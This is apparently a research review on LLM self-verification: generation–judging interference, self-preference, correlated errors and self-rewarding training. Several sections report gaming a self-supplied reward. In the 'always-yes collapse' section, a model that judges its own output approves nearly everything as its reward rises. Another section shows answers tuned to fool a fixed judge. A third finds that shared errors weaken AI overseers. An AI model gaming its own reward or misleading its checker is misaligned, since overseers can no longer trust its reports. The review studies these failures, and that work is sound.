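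The mixed model had the largest drop, and it erred by rejecting too many correct responses rather than accepting too many wrong ones. It followed instructions correctly in 93.5% of cases but scored only 27.5 when judging its reasoning on the same test. Since so few of its responses were wrong, it must have rejected at least 70% of the correct ones to score that low. The researchers suspect that it had learned to rely on superficial patterns in the text. But they counted a missing or unreadable verdict as a rejection, so the model may instead have stopped giving verdicts in the required form. Merging the weights of the separately trained models produced a model that scored 82.3 at judging reasoning, close to the fine-tuned model's 83.3. One network can therefore combine these skills without such a drop, although the mixed model also trained for more steps than any single-domain model.

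Training on tool use, by contrast, improved the model's judgement of reasoning on all four tests. The model's own accuracy changed by less than four points on three of them, so a change in the share of correct answers explains little of the improvement. The researchers attribute it to the task, which requires the model to read the result of each tool call before deciding what to do next. The reward still depended only on the outcome, so this was generation training, but the task gave the model practice at checking. The effect of generation training on a model's judgement may therefore depend heavily on whether the task requires the model to respond to its own mistakes.

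### Rewarding only verdicts

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* describes training a model to judge its own solutions. An automatic check first graded the solutions. The model then received a problem and one of its solutions, reasoned about the solution and gave a verdict, earning a reward if the verdict matched the grade. The researchers used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions so that always answering "correct" would earn only half the rewards.

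This training improved solving about as much as ordinary training did, even though it never rewarded a solution. The table gives the average accuracy on six mathematics tests, along with three ways to combine the rewards.

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Verdicts only | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Both rewards in every step | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
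| Verdicts first, then solutions | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
| Alternating phases | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

The models trained only on verdicts also used significantly fewer tokens to solve a problem. The researchers suggest that these models check when there is reason to suspect an error, and skip the empty checks that lengthen many reasoning texts. The test with planted mistakes supports this, since the model trained on verdicts recovered from them most often.

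The two directions differ, probably because judging a mathematical solution usually involves solving at least part of the problem. When a verdict is right, GRPO reinforces all the reasoning that led to it, much of which would also help the model write a solution. Solving doesn't require the model to judge a finished answer, so rewarding solutions gives it no direct practice at saying "incorrect". This explanation would also fit the weak correlation between answering and judging that Lin and colleagues measured across models.

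Training on one task changed performance on the other, so the two tasks must share some weights that matter to both, as the interference thesis assumes. But the effect was positive, which weakens another of the thesis's premises by showing that the two tasks need not require conflicting changes to those weights.

### Mixing, sequencing and alternating the rewards

The three combined schedules in the table use the same two rewards. In mixed training, every step includes both solutions and verdicts. In the sequential schedule, the model trains on verdicts for 400 steps and then on solutions for 600. In the alternating schedule, each phase of training on verdicts follows a phase of training on solutions, and the model judges the solutions from that earlier phase.

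Training that alternated between the two objectives beat training on solutions alone at every model size, by 2.5, 0.9 and 1.4 points. Mixed training did worse than alternating training at every size, and at 7 billion parameters it scored 1.7 points below training on solutions alone. The researchers attribute the alternating schedule's advantage to optimising the two objectives separately. Cobbe and colleagues similarly found that game-playing agents learned faster when acting and judging were trained in separate phases.

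However, the evidence that mixing does harm is weak. At 7 billion parameters, the mixed model's whole deficit comes from two small competition tests. It scored 9.8% on AIME 2025 and 59.2% on AMC 2023, against 18.1% and 65.3% for the model trained on solutions. The mixed model did slightly better on the other four tests, averaging 38.6% against 37.6%. The case for combining the rewards is also weak at 3 billion parameters, where no schedule for combining them did better than training on verdicts alone.

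The comparison of schedules covers only solving accuracy, so it doesn't show which schedule produces the best judge. The sequential schedule could have been a particularly good test of interference, because the model had learned to judge by step 400 and was rewarded only for solutions during the remaining 600 steps. Comparing how well the step-400 and step-1,000 versions judged the same set of answers would have shown directly whether training on solutions erodes a recently learned skill.

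All of these experiments used math problems and models of at most 7 billion parameters, and the researchers say they don't know whether the effects hold in larger models or in other areas such as planning. Training on verdicts also takes more compute, because the model has to generate and learn from a verdict as well as a solution.

### Judging an answer against a passage

*Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?* (Bandyopadhyay, 2026) reports damage in both directions on a different kind of task. Two models answered questions from four reading-comprehension benchmarks, and each then judged its own answers. The only source of information was a passage in the prompt, so unlike in a trivia test, the models had the evidence they needed for both tasks.

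Even so, the models answered more accurately than they judged on SQuAD 2.0, DROP and HotpotQA, but not on the fourth benchmark, MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* found the same tendency in multiple-choice reasoning, program synthesis and multi-step problems. Such a gap can exist without interference, but Bandyopadhyay also looked for its cause inside the models and then tested the effect of training.

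When judging, the models attended 3 to 5 times less to the passage than when answering, and they barely attended to the candidate answer. With so little attention to either text, they can't compare the two well, and their verdicts may mostly reflect a general tendency to say "correct". By contrast, the consistency heads that Bertolazzi and colleagues found attend strongly to the digits they compare.

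Attention is an imperfect measure of how much a model uses a piece of text, though. A judging prompt contains more text than an answering prompt, which leaves less attention for each part. A model can also gather information from the passage at an intermediate word and read it from there later, without attending to the passage again. Changing the passage or the answer and measuring the effect on the verdict would be a stronger test.

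For training, Bandyopadhyay used LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix *W*, the new matrix is:

$$W' = W + BA$$

*B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide, so they contain few numbers. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, then *B* and *A* together contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in *W*. Such a small addition can still change a model's behaviour a great deal. Fine-tuning on answers made the models accept too many answers, and fine-tuning on evaluation made them worse at answering.

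After training on answers, the models accepted too many answers as correct, which is the most direct support for the interference thesis in these experiments. But the training could have lowered their threshold for labeling an answer "correct" without removing the information they use to tell right answers from wrong ones. If the fine-tuned models judged their own new answers, more convincing errors could also have contributed.

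A result from *The Value Axis* (2026) suggests how the threshold could move. The paper measured a direction in a model's activations that indicates whether the model is on the right track. Supervised fine-tuning on a benchmark's questions and answers raised this internal value for answers to new questions from the same benchmark, but not for answers from other benchmarks. If the value also rises for wrong answers, a judge that relies on it will accept more of them. But the paper measured this on reference answers, which are correct, so the higher value could equally reflect a better ability to recognise correct answers.

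LoRA also lets a developer avoid the over-acceptance. It leaves the original weights intact, so the developer can switch off the added weights whenever the model has to judge. This restores the model's original judging behavior without storing a second full network.

### Why training on verdicts helped in one study and hurt in the other

The two studies had different results for how training on verdicts affects answering. Because the studies differ in several ways, none of these differences is established as the cause, but three are plausible.

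The training method is probably the most important. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from a given verdict, however unlikely it was to give that verdict itself. In reinforcement learning, it learns only from verdicts it has sampled. Suppose the model gives the right verdict with probability *p*. The average push towards it, measured on the logit, is:

$$\text{supervised: } 1-p \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning: } p\,(1-p)$$

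The second expression assumes a reward of 1 for the right verdict and omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If *p* is 0.01, the supervised push is 100 times stronger. Supervised training therefore changes the weights most where the model's behaviour is furthest from the target, and such changes are more likely to disturb other abilities. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens behaviour the model already shows some of the time.

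*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a related weakness of supervised training. The researchers trained a verifier to imitate the feedback that the same model gives when it can see a reference solution. At test time the verifier had to continue from its own words, and once these drifted from the examples, it was working from text unlike any it had been trained on. The researchers added reinforcement learning on the verdicts to make them more accurate. This weakness affects the quality of checking rather than answering, but both problems arise because supervised examples differ from what the model would write.

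What the model writes before its verdict could matter as much. The models trained to give verdicts in mathematics reasoned first, so the training reinforced calculations and logical steps that also help solve problems. If a training example contains only a question, an answer and a one-word verdict, the model gets no practice at reasoning. It may even learn to give a verdict when a user provides a passage and a question and wants an answer.

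Solving and checking also overlap more in some tasks than in others. Checking a mathematical solution often requires the same calculation as producing one. In reading comprehension, answering a question often means finding a short phrase in the passage, while checking an answer ends in a choice between two words, so practice at checking may teach the model little about finding the phrase.

One way to keep a model practised at answering during supervised training is to include an answer in each training example. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) uses a template in which the model answers the user's request, then appends a block of scores from 0 to 9 for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. A developer can also restrict the supervised loss to the scores, which doesn't directly train the model to answer differently, although the gradient still passes through the weights that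 produce the answer.

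## Why models accept their own wrong answers

Training can make a model better at checking other models' answers but more likely to accept its own wrong ones. Lu and colleagues found this pattern in two families of open models. The explanation must involve something particular to a model's own mistakes, because a general loss of judgement would also make the model worse at checking other models' answers.

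### Judging other models and itself

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks covering logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, mathematics, common sense and academic subjects. The models solved the problems and also judged solutions. The researchers compared self-verification with same-family verification, in which a model judged a related model's solutions (for example, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 judged the 8-billion-parameter version), and cross-family verification, in which it judged an unrelated model's solutions. A base model and its post-trained version counted as separate families. The prompt always described the solution as a student's, so no model was told that it was judging its own work.

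Among the 21 post-trained models, better solvers usually judged answers more accurately. But they also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers written by themselves or by models in the same family, and a slightly smaller share of those from other families. Verifier gain, the accuracy that checking adds, was lowest when models checked their own answers, and it was no higher for better solvers.

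The researchers compared the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models with their base versions to isolate the effect of post-training. Post-training raised solving accuracy by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. In self-verification, the post-trained models in both families accepted more wrong answers and had a lower verifier gain, although they also rejected fewer right answers. Both families improved at cross-family verification, especially Qwen3.

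The cross-family result is close to a test on a fixed answer set. The base Qwen3 models judged 32 models from other families and the post-trained ones judged 31, with 26 in common. The rest of the comparison favours the post-trained models, because they judged the base models' answers while the base models judged the post-trained models' more convincing ones. Base models are also less trained to follow instructions, so some of the improvement may come from understanding the prompt better. Still, post-training does not seem to have damaged the general ability to check an answer. Any damage was limited to checking the model's own answers and, in Qwen3's case, those of other models in its family.

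### Harder errors and earlier checks

Two other explanations don't assume that post-training damaged the model's ability to judge. The first is that post-training changed the answers as well as the judge, and the errors that remained might have fooled any judge.

A developer can test whether a model is lenient towards its own wrong answers by giving the same answers to other judges. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking individual steps in difficult mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at rejecting wrong steps in its own solutions than in any other model's. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may simply have been hard to find.

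In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran this test on a larger scale with six open models that answer questions about medical images. Every model judged every wrong answer from all six without being told which model had written it, giving 122,364 verdicts. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of judging one's own error from two other effects: some judges are more lenient in general, and some models' errors are easier to accept.

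All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than another model's, with odds of acceptance between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high. If a model would accept another model's wrong answer half the time, it would accept its own about 70% of the time at the low end of that range and about 90% at the high end. The difficulty of the errors therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least for these models. But Jin and colleagues did not compare the models with earlier versions, so their study doesn't show whether training created the effect.

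The second explanation is that the strongest models already check their work while solving. Suppose a model makes 40 errors on a set of problems and can recognise half of them. If it checks only when asked, it accepts 20 of the 40 wrong answers, a false positive rate of 50%. If it instead checks while solving and corrects those 20, it accepts all 20 remaining errors, and its false positive rate rises to 100% even though its judgement is the same. An unrelated model that recognises half of the remaining errors would still be useful.

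This reproduces the pattern that Lu and colleagues found, and it fits Qwen3, whose solutions nearly always contained phrases such as "let me check". It fits Qwen2.5 poorly, because that family's solutions rarely contained them, yet post-training still made its models accept more of their own wrong answers. However, searching for phrases is a crude way to measure checking, because it counts a "wait" that no check follows and misses recalculation done without such a phrase.

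### Making the same mistake twice

A judge that shares the solver's misconception cannot see the error. Many judges check an answer by solving the problem again and comparing the results. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake:

$$\text{FPR} = P(\text{judge wrong} \mid \text{answer wrong}) \times P(\text{same wrong answer} \mid \text{both wrong})$$

Both factors are likely to be high when a model judges itself. Jin and colleagues had models answer questions again without seeing their original wrong answers. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the old error or was compatible with it.

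Generation training could change the two factors in different directions for different answers. In the invented figures below, training makes the model better at solving problems, so it fails less often on questions that other models get wrong. Training also makes the model's repeated attempts more alike, so when it retries a question it got wrong, it usually fails the same way again.

| Answers being judged | Judge also wrong | Same wrong answer | Wrong answers accepted |
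|---|---|---|---|
| Another model's, before training | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Another model's, after training | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Its own, before training | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Its own, after training | 90% | 80% | 72% |

This judge gets better at evaluating other models' answers and much worse at evaluating its own, as Lu and colleagues observed, even though its method of checking never changes. It would pass a test for interference that uses a fixed set of answers, but someone who relies on the model to catch its own errors would still be worse off.

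Giving the verifier separate weights would not necessarily stop it from accepting the generator's wrong answers. Another model from the same family has its own weights, but similar training may have taught it the same mistakes. In the Qwen3 family, post-training raised the false positive rate and lowered the gain in same-family verification as well as in self-verification. Harder errors may explain some of this, but shared weights cannot explain the same-family result. To be useful, a second verifier has to make different mistakes from the generator, which a second copy of the network may not do.

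Lu and colleagues tested 12 post-trained models and found that verifiers accept more wrong answers from solvers similar to themselves. They measured similarity by converting each solution into a list of numbers that represents its content, then comparing two models' solutions to the same problems. Across the 108 pairs from different families, verifier gain also tended to be lower when solutions were more similar. A second measure, based on the probability the verifier assigned to the solver's text, showed the same trend after they corrected for some texts being more predictable to every model.

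These are correlations between pairs of models, and similar solutions may share a style, a method or a mistake. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured shared choices more directly, including choices of the same wrong option. On multiple-choice questions, they compared how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

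$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

For example, two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would agree on 65.3% of them if their answers were independent. If they actually agree on 75%, their similarity is 0.28. The full measure uses the probabilities that the models assign to the options.

Nine judges then marked free-text answers from other models as right or wrong, without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for the judged model's accuracy, with partial correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

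Choosing a judge from another company reduces the overlap in errors but doesn't eliminate it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard of four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and, where they knew it, architecture.

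Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for marking the others, which makes the formula above exact. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, because the judge credited every mistake they shared with it. Models stronger than the judge lost marks, because the judge could not credit a right answer to a question it had got wrong.

The finding that stronger models are better cross-family judges is compatible with errors converging as models improve, because the two factors in the formula can move in opposite directions. A stronger judge is wrong less often, but when it is wrong, it is more likely to share the mistake. The errors that go uncaught will then be the ones that many models make. According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), a check for contradictions cannot detect shared errors that are internally consistent. *Decision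 Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge, and moving to each vendor's higher-tier model did not remove them.

### Recognising and favouring its own text

Models might also accept their own errors because they favour their own writing. Researchers call this self-preference, and some suggested early on that it depends on self-recognition, the ability to tell one's own text from others'. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) gave models two summaries of a news article and asked which they had written and which was better. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time when the other came from a person or one of two other models. After fine-tuning on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 identified theirs more than 90% of the time.

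The researchers fine-tuned several versions of these two models, some to recognise their own summaries and others on unrelated tasks such as comparing length. The better a version recognised its own text, the more it preferred that text, and the relationship was roughly linear. They also labelled the summaries with false authors. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the summary under its own name, but on the other the labels made no clear difference.

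Panickssery and colleagues note that the correlation does not prove that recognition causes preference. The result is also hard to apply to self-verification, where a model usually evaluates one answer at a time. When the models evaluated a single summary, only GPT-4 could identify its own with more than trivial accuracy, and it still rarely labeled a summary as its own.

Summaries have no right answer, so a model that prefers its own may simply write better ones. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this by subtracting a reference judgement of quality from the score that a model gives itself. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) instead used questions with checkable answers in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming, and had eleven models compare their own answers with those of seven others.

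Most of the self-preference among strong models was justified. On MATH500 problems where only one of the two models' solutions was right and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 preferred its own, its own was correct 97% of the time. Better solvers were also better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three tests. But when Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and the other model was right, it chose its own solution 86% of the time. Stronger models showed this harmful preference more often than weaker ones, though they made fewer errors. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced the preference.

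The 86% does not by itself show favouritism. The questions a model gets wrong are usually hard for it, so it may judge the answers badly whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added a control for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and measured how much the judge's preference for the wrong answer over the right one fell.

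Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained over 37,448 comparisons. On the summaries that Panickssery and colleagues used, the preference reversed. When another model's summary was better, GPT-4 preferred its own less often than it preferred other models' worse summaries, by 18 and 23 percentage points on the two datasets.

The remaining preference is concentrated in certain models. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 on MMLU when the judge's own answer was wrong and the alternative was right. The last column subtracts the preference for another model's wrong answer.

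| Model size | Preference for its own wrong answer | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 53.9% | 2.8 |
| 7B | 52.8% | 10.3 |
| 14B | 60.0% | 12.9 |
| 32B | 67.6% | 17.1 |
| 72B | 62.0% | 19.3 |

The excess grows with model size, although the figure for the largest model comes from only 50 questions. The excess could still reflect shared mistakes, since another model may have chosen a different wrong option that the judge finds less plausible. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only wrong answers that matched the judge's. They report noisier but consistent results, which suggests that agreement on the answer is not the whole cause. They also found that longer reasoning reduced the excess in some cases but often increased it in Qwen models, a less encouraging result than that of Chen and colleagues.

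### The same error under a different author

Models also tend to correct an error less often when it appears in their own reply than when it appears in a user's message. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by inserting the same error in either place and letting the model continue. It measured the blind spot, which is the proportional drop in accuracy when the error is the model's own. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 60% of the time when the error is the user's and 21% when it is the model's own has a blind spot of 1 − 0.21/0.60, or 65%. The average across 14 models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%.

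The models evidently had the knowledge to correct many of these errors but failed to use it. Appending the word "Wait" to the flawed reply reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. In two models, Tsui also found a direction in the activations that separates the two positions, and shifting the activations towards the user's side made the models correct themselves more often.

However, the size of the blind spot depends on the artificial errors. When Tsui put errors that models had actually made and left uncorrected into a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. The blind spot also can't explain the results of Lu and colleagues or of Jin and colleagues, because both teams presented the answers in a fresh prompt.

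Tsui attributes the blind spot to supervised fine-tuning on polished answers. Most examples in five common fine-tuning datasets contain no correction words, such as "wait" or "however", so models rarely see a mistake followed by its repair. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples that included corrections cut the blind spot by 76.0%. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, and Tsui credits reinforcement learning on outcomes with encouraging them to correct themselves. Training on clean answers may therefore increase this form of leniency, while rewarding correct answers may reduce it.

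### Choosing among eight attempts

A model that sometimes finds the right answer may still fail to select it from among its attempts. In 2026, Jain tested this in *The Self-Verification Cliff* by sampling eight answers to each of 86 AIME problems. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right answer on 54.7% of the problems but picked a right one on only 41.9%. Jiang and colleagues had found similar difficulty in older models.

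Jain calculates that GPT-5.4-mini recovered 36% of the possible improvement from choosing well among its eight attempts, and Gemini-3.5-flash 43%. If that improvement is measured from the accuracy of a single attempt, GPT-5.4-mini's single attempts were right about 35% of the time, and its judgement added about seven percentage points. Majority voting did not solve the problem, since it cannot help when most of the attempts share a mistake or the right answer appears only once.

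The sample is small, and the difference between 54.7% and 41.9% is 11 problems. Jain also reports that the gap was larger for the stronger of the two models, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The study includes no earlier checkpoint of either model, so the gap is not evidence that training made selection worse.

Replacing the judge with a stronger model from another family improved the selection by 3.5 percentage points (three problems), while replacing it with a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points (two problems). If this pattern holds, an independent judge helps only if it is also capable enough.

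Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found a similar trade-off in a review of 30 programs, tutorials and scripts that contained 150 planted errors. A fresh session of the model that had apparently written the texts did about as well as GPT-5.4, a model from another company, and the difference was not statistically significant. A much weaker outside model did no better than the original one. But the models found different errors. Together, one review by the original model and one by GPT-5.4 caught 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model.

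Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the benefit may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from combining two models. The records of the original model's reviews are also incomplete, and Song excluded one run because its origin was uncertain. Because the errors were planted, the experiment compares what reviewers overlook in general, not how a model treats its own mistakes.

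## Models trained on their own judgements

A model's leniency towards its own wrong answers does the most harm when the model is trained on its own verdicts. Under RLVR, an automatic check determines the reward, so a model that starts accepting its own mistakes still gets no reward for them. For tasks without such a check, some developers use the model's own verdict as the reward. Training can then raise the reward by improving the model's answers or by making its judgements more lenient. In one such experiment, the reward rose while the model became much worse at its task.

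### Two ways to raise the reward

An external judge has its own weights, which the model's training cannot alter. The model may learn to write answers that fool this judge, but the judge's standard for any given answer stays the same. With shared weights θ, the average reward for a question depends on the weights in two places:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R_\theta(y)$$

Here π(*y*) is the probability that the model writes answer *y*, and *R*(*y*) is the score it then gives that answer. The gradient has two parts:

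$$\nabla J = \sum_y R_\theta(y)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y) + \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla R_\theta(y)$$

The first part makes high-scoring answers more common. The second raises the scores of answers the model already writes, and is zero when the judge is external. In the invented figures below, each accepted answer earns a reward of 1, and making the judge more lenient increases the reward more than improving the answers does.

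| | Answers that are right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 90% | 50% | 0.66 |
| Better answers | 60% | 90% | 50% | 0.74 |
| More lenient judge | 40% | 95% | 80% | 0.86 |

However, standard GRPO uses only the first part. It treats each sampled reward as a fixed number and adjusts the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The second part contributes only if training also reinforces the verdict's tokens.

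### Always-yes collapse

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, trained a model from the company Cohere to follow instructions with several requirements. Their method works as follows:

1. Before training, another model turns each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. If the prompt asks for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", the checklist has a question for each requirement.
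2. The model being trained writes eight responses to the prompt.
3. A verifier answers every checklist question for every response. In the simplest version, the reward is the share of "yes" verdicts, so a response that meets two of three requirements earns 0.67.
4. GRPO makes the higher-scoring responses more probable.

The method worked well with a separate verifier. The researchers tested the 7-billion-parameter Command R7B on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check. Its score rose from 73.9% to 84.2% after 500 training steps with the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS as verifier, and to 85.0% with the 120-billion-parameter version. The smaller verifier was good enough even though it was fairly lenient: it marked as met about 28% of the requirements that the starting model's responses had failed.

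When Command R7B acted as its own verifier without safeguards, its IFEval score fell to 55.1% by step 400, although the measured reward rose. Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse, in which the verifier outputs "yes" for almost every item whether or not the response satisfies it.

They give two reasons for it. First, the verifier starts with the generator's biases, so it may be most overconfident about the responses the generator writes most easily. Second, nothing in the objective favours better responses over a more permissive verifier, a problem they call gradient coupling.

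Another of their runs suggests that shared biases are not enough to cause the collapse. When a frozen copy of the starting model acted as the verifier, the trained model scored 73.8% at step 200, almost exactly where it began. The frozen copy had the same biases the live verifier started with. A poor verifier can explain the lack of progress, but the collapse seems to require one that changes during training. The comparison is imperfect because the frozen run was half as long and the two may have differed in other settings.

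### How the update reaches the verifier

The complete method adds two terms to the generator's objective:

$$J = J_{\text{gen}} + \lambda_v J_{\text{ver}} - \lambda_p J_{\text{part}}$$

The first term rewards responses for their checklist scores. The second rewards verdicts that match a label, and the third penalises certain "yes" verdicts, so both act directly on the verifier's tokens. The run that collapsed had neither safeguard, so the first term is the only one of the three that could explain how the verifier changed.

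Dash and colleagues do not spell out the gradient of that term, so it is unclear whether training adjusted only the response tokens or the verdict tokens as well. If it adjusted only the response tokens, as in standard GRPO, it put no direct pressure on the verifier to output "yes". GRPO also subtracts the group's average, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the advantages unchanged. The verifier could then have become lenient only as a side effect of changes to the weights it shares with the generator. If training also reinforced the verdict tokens, it rewarded "yes" directly. The researchers say that they optimised the generator and verifier jointly using the verifier's own reward, which is consistent with training on the verdict tokens but does not confirm it. Their argument about gradient coupling also depends on the verdict tokens being trained, because otherwise the update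 leaves out the part of the gradient that makes the verifier more lenient.

A judge that approves everything gives every response the same reward, which would stop learning and hold the IFEval score steady, so the score's collapse needs a further explanation. The damage may come just before the judge starts approving everything, when rejections are rare. If seven responses earn 1 and the eighth earns 0.8, standard GRPO gives the eighth an advantage of −2.65. If that rejection was a mistake, training pushes hard against a good response.

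### Keeping the verifier strict

To stabilise training, Dash and colleagues had the verifier judge each item several times and used the share of "yes" votes. They also added three safeguards:

- **Labelled examples** come from a fixed set of responses with known verdicts. The model earns a reward for giving the right verdict.
- **Replay** adds the model's own recent responses to this training. An item becomes a positive example if at least 75% of the votes are "yes" and a negative one if at most 37.5% are.
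- **A penalty on approval** applies to responses that have failed at least one item. It makes "yes" less likely on every item of such a response that received any "yes" votes.

The table shows the results after 100 steps, with each row changing one setting from the row above.

| Version | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.9% |
| Labelled examples, three votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.8% |
| Penalty weight reduced to 0.1 | 75.6% |
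| Replay added | 76.3% |
| Eight votes instead of three | 77.0% |

The best version gained about three points, compared with 8.5 points after 200 steps with the smaller external verifier. These runs were also much shorter than the one that collapsed, so they don't show that the safeguards would prevent collapse over 400 steps.

Two of the safeguards also depend on the verdicts they are meant to correct. If the verifier approves everything, no response counts as failed, so the penalty has nothing to act on and replay produces only positive examples. The labelled examples are the only independent check. The penalty can also discourage correct verdicts. If a response has three bullet points about Paris but uses the forbidden word "travel", the penalty discourages "yes" on the two requirements the response meets. This may be why the larger weight worked less well.

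Sharing weights could even limit exploitation if the judge has its own training. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) gives a proof for a network with a shared trunk and separate heads, assuming that training the judge and an editor constrains every direction in which the trunk could change. Under that assumption, the generator can exploit the judge only through its own small head, whereas a separate generator could use all of its weights. The proof does not apply to the run that collapsed, which had no independent training in judging and no separate heads.

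### Judges that stay fixed during each round

In earlier work, a model rewarded itself without collapsing. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, first fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on human-written responses and 1,630 examples of judging. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each out of five. The researchers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and trained the next version on these pairs with DPO. The judge stayed fixed while each version trained, and the new version became the judge for the next round.

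After two such rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, had risen from 9.9% to 20.4%. On a fixed set of responses that people had ranked, the share of pairs it ordered correctly rose from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%. The self-rewarding rounds trained the model only to generate responses, so generation training did not damage its ability to rank a fixed set of answers. But this measure would not detect whether the model had started giving every response a higher score. The responses also more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues left open whether the model could exploit its own reward.

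*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tested the effect of training a model's judgements on its own preferences. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 judged responses, compared pairs of its judgements, and learned to produce the kind it preferred. By the second round, it preferred the judgement that gave the higher score 97.7% of the time, up from 63.0% in the first. The average score it gave a fixed set of responses from the starting model rose from 4.1 out of 5 to more than 4.7. Because the responses did not change, this is clear evidence that the model became more lenient.

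The model could still rank responses after training. On 170 pairs of responses from the starting model, its agreement with GPT-4 was 56.0% before any training and 57.4% after four rounds, the last two of which trained only the responses. A comparison model that never trained its verdicts on its own preferences went from 51.5% to 53.0% over four rounds. These differences are small for so few pairs, but neither model shows the loss of ranking ability expected from interference.

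A fixed judge can also filter training data. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) had Qwen3 models write eight solutions to each problem and check them in three ways. For each solution, the model tried to reconstruct the question from the solution, looked for factual and logical errors, and judged whether the solution was correct. Each check ran five times, and a solution had to pass all 15 runs. Lee and Liang then fine-tuned the model on the accepted solutions in a single round.

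The 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 59.3% to 69.3% on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition and from 39.3% to 46.0% on HMMT, another mathematics competition. A simpler filter that judged only whether the solution was correct produced about half the improvement in mathematics. In programming, training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse, so the verdicts must have contained useful information.

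Requiring unanimous approval helps only with errors that the model sometimes notices. If the model accepted a wrong solution half the time, independently at each check, the solution would pass all 15 checks about once in 33,000 attempts. A mistake that the model always accepts would pass every time. Lee and Liang warn that their method could reinforce such mistakes and make models more confident in flawed reasoning. They did not measure whether fine-tuning changed how well the models judged answers.

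In these studies, the model could not earn more reward during an update by making its judge more lenient. The theory in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) likewise separates the judge from the model being updated, using a fixed copy of the current model to supply each round's rewards. Choosing between responses also reduces the benefit of leniency. If the judge gives every response five out of five, Yuan and colleagues' method has no pairs to train on, so progress stops.

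### Answers that fool a fixed judge

Keeping the judge fixed does not prevent the generator from exploiting it. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B judge its own answers to GSM8K problems and trained it with DPO to prefer the accepted ones. The required answer format suppressed the model's reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20%. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, but accuracy did not improve.

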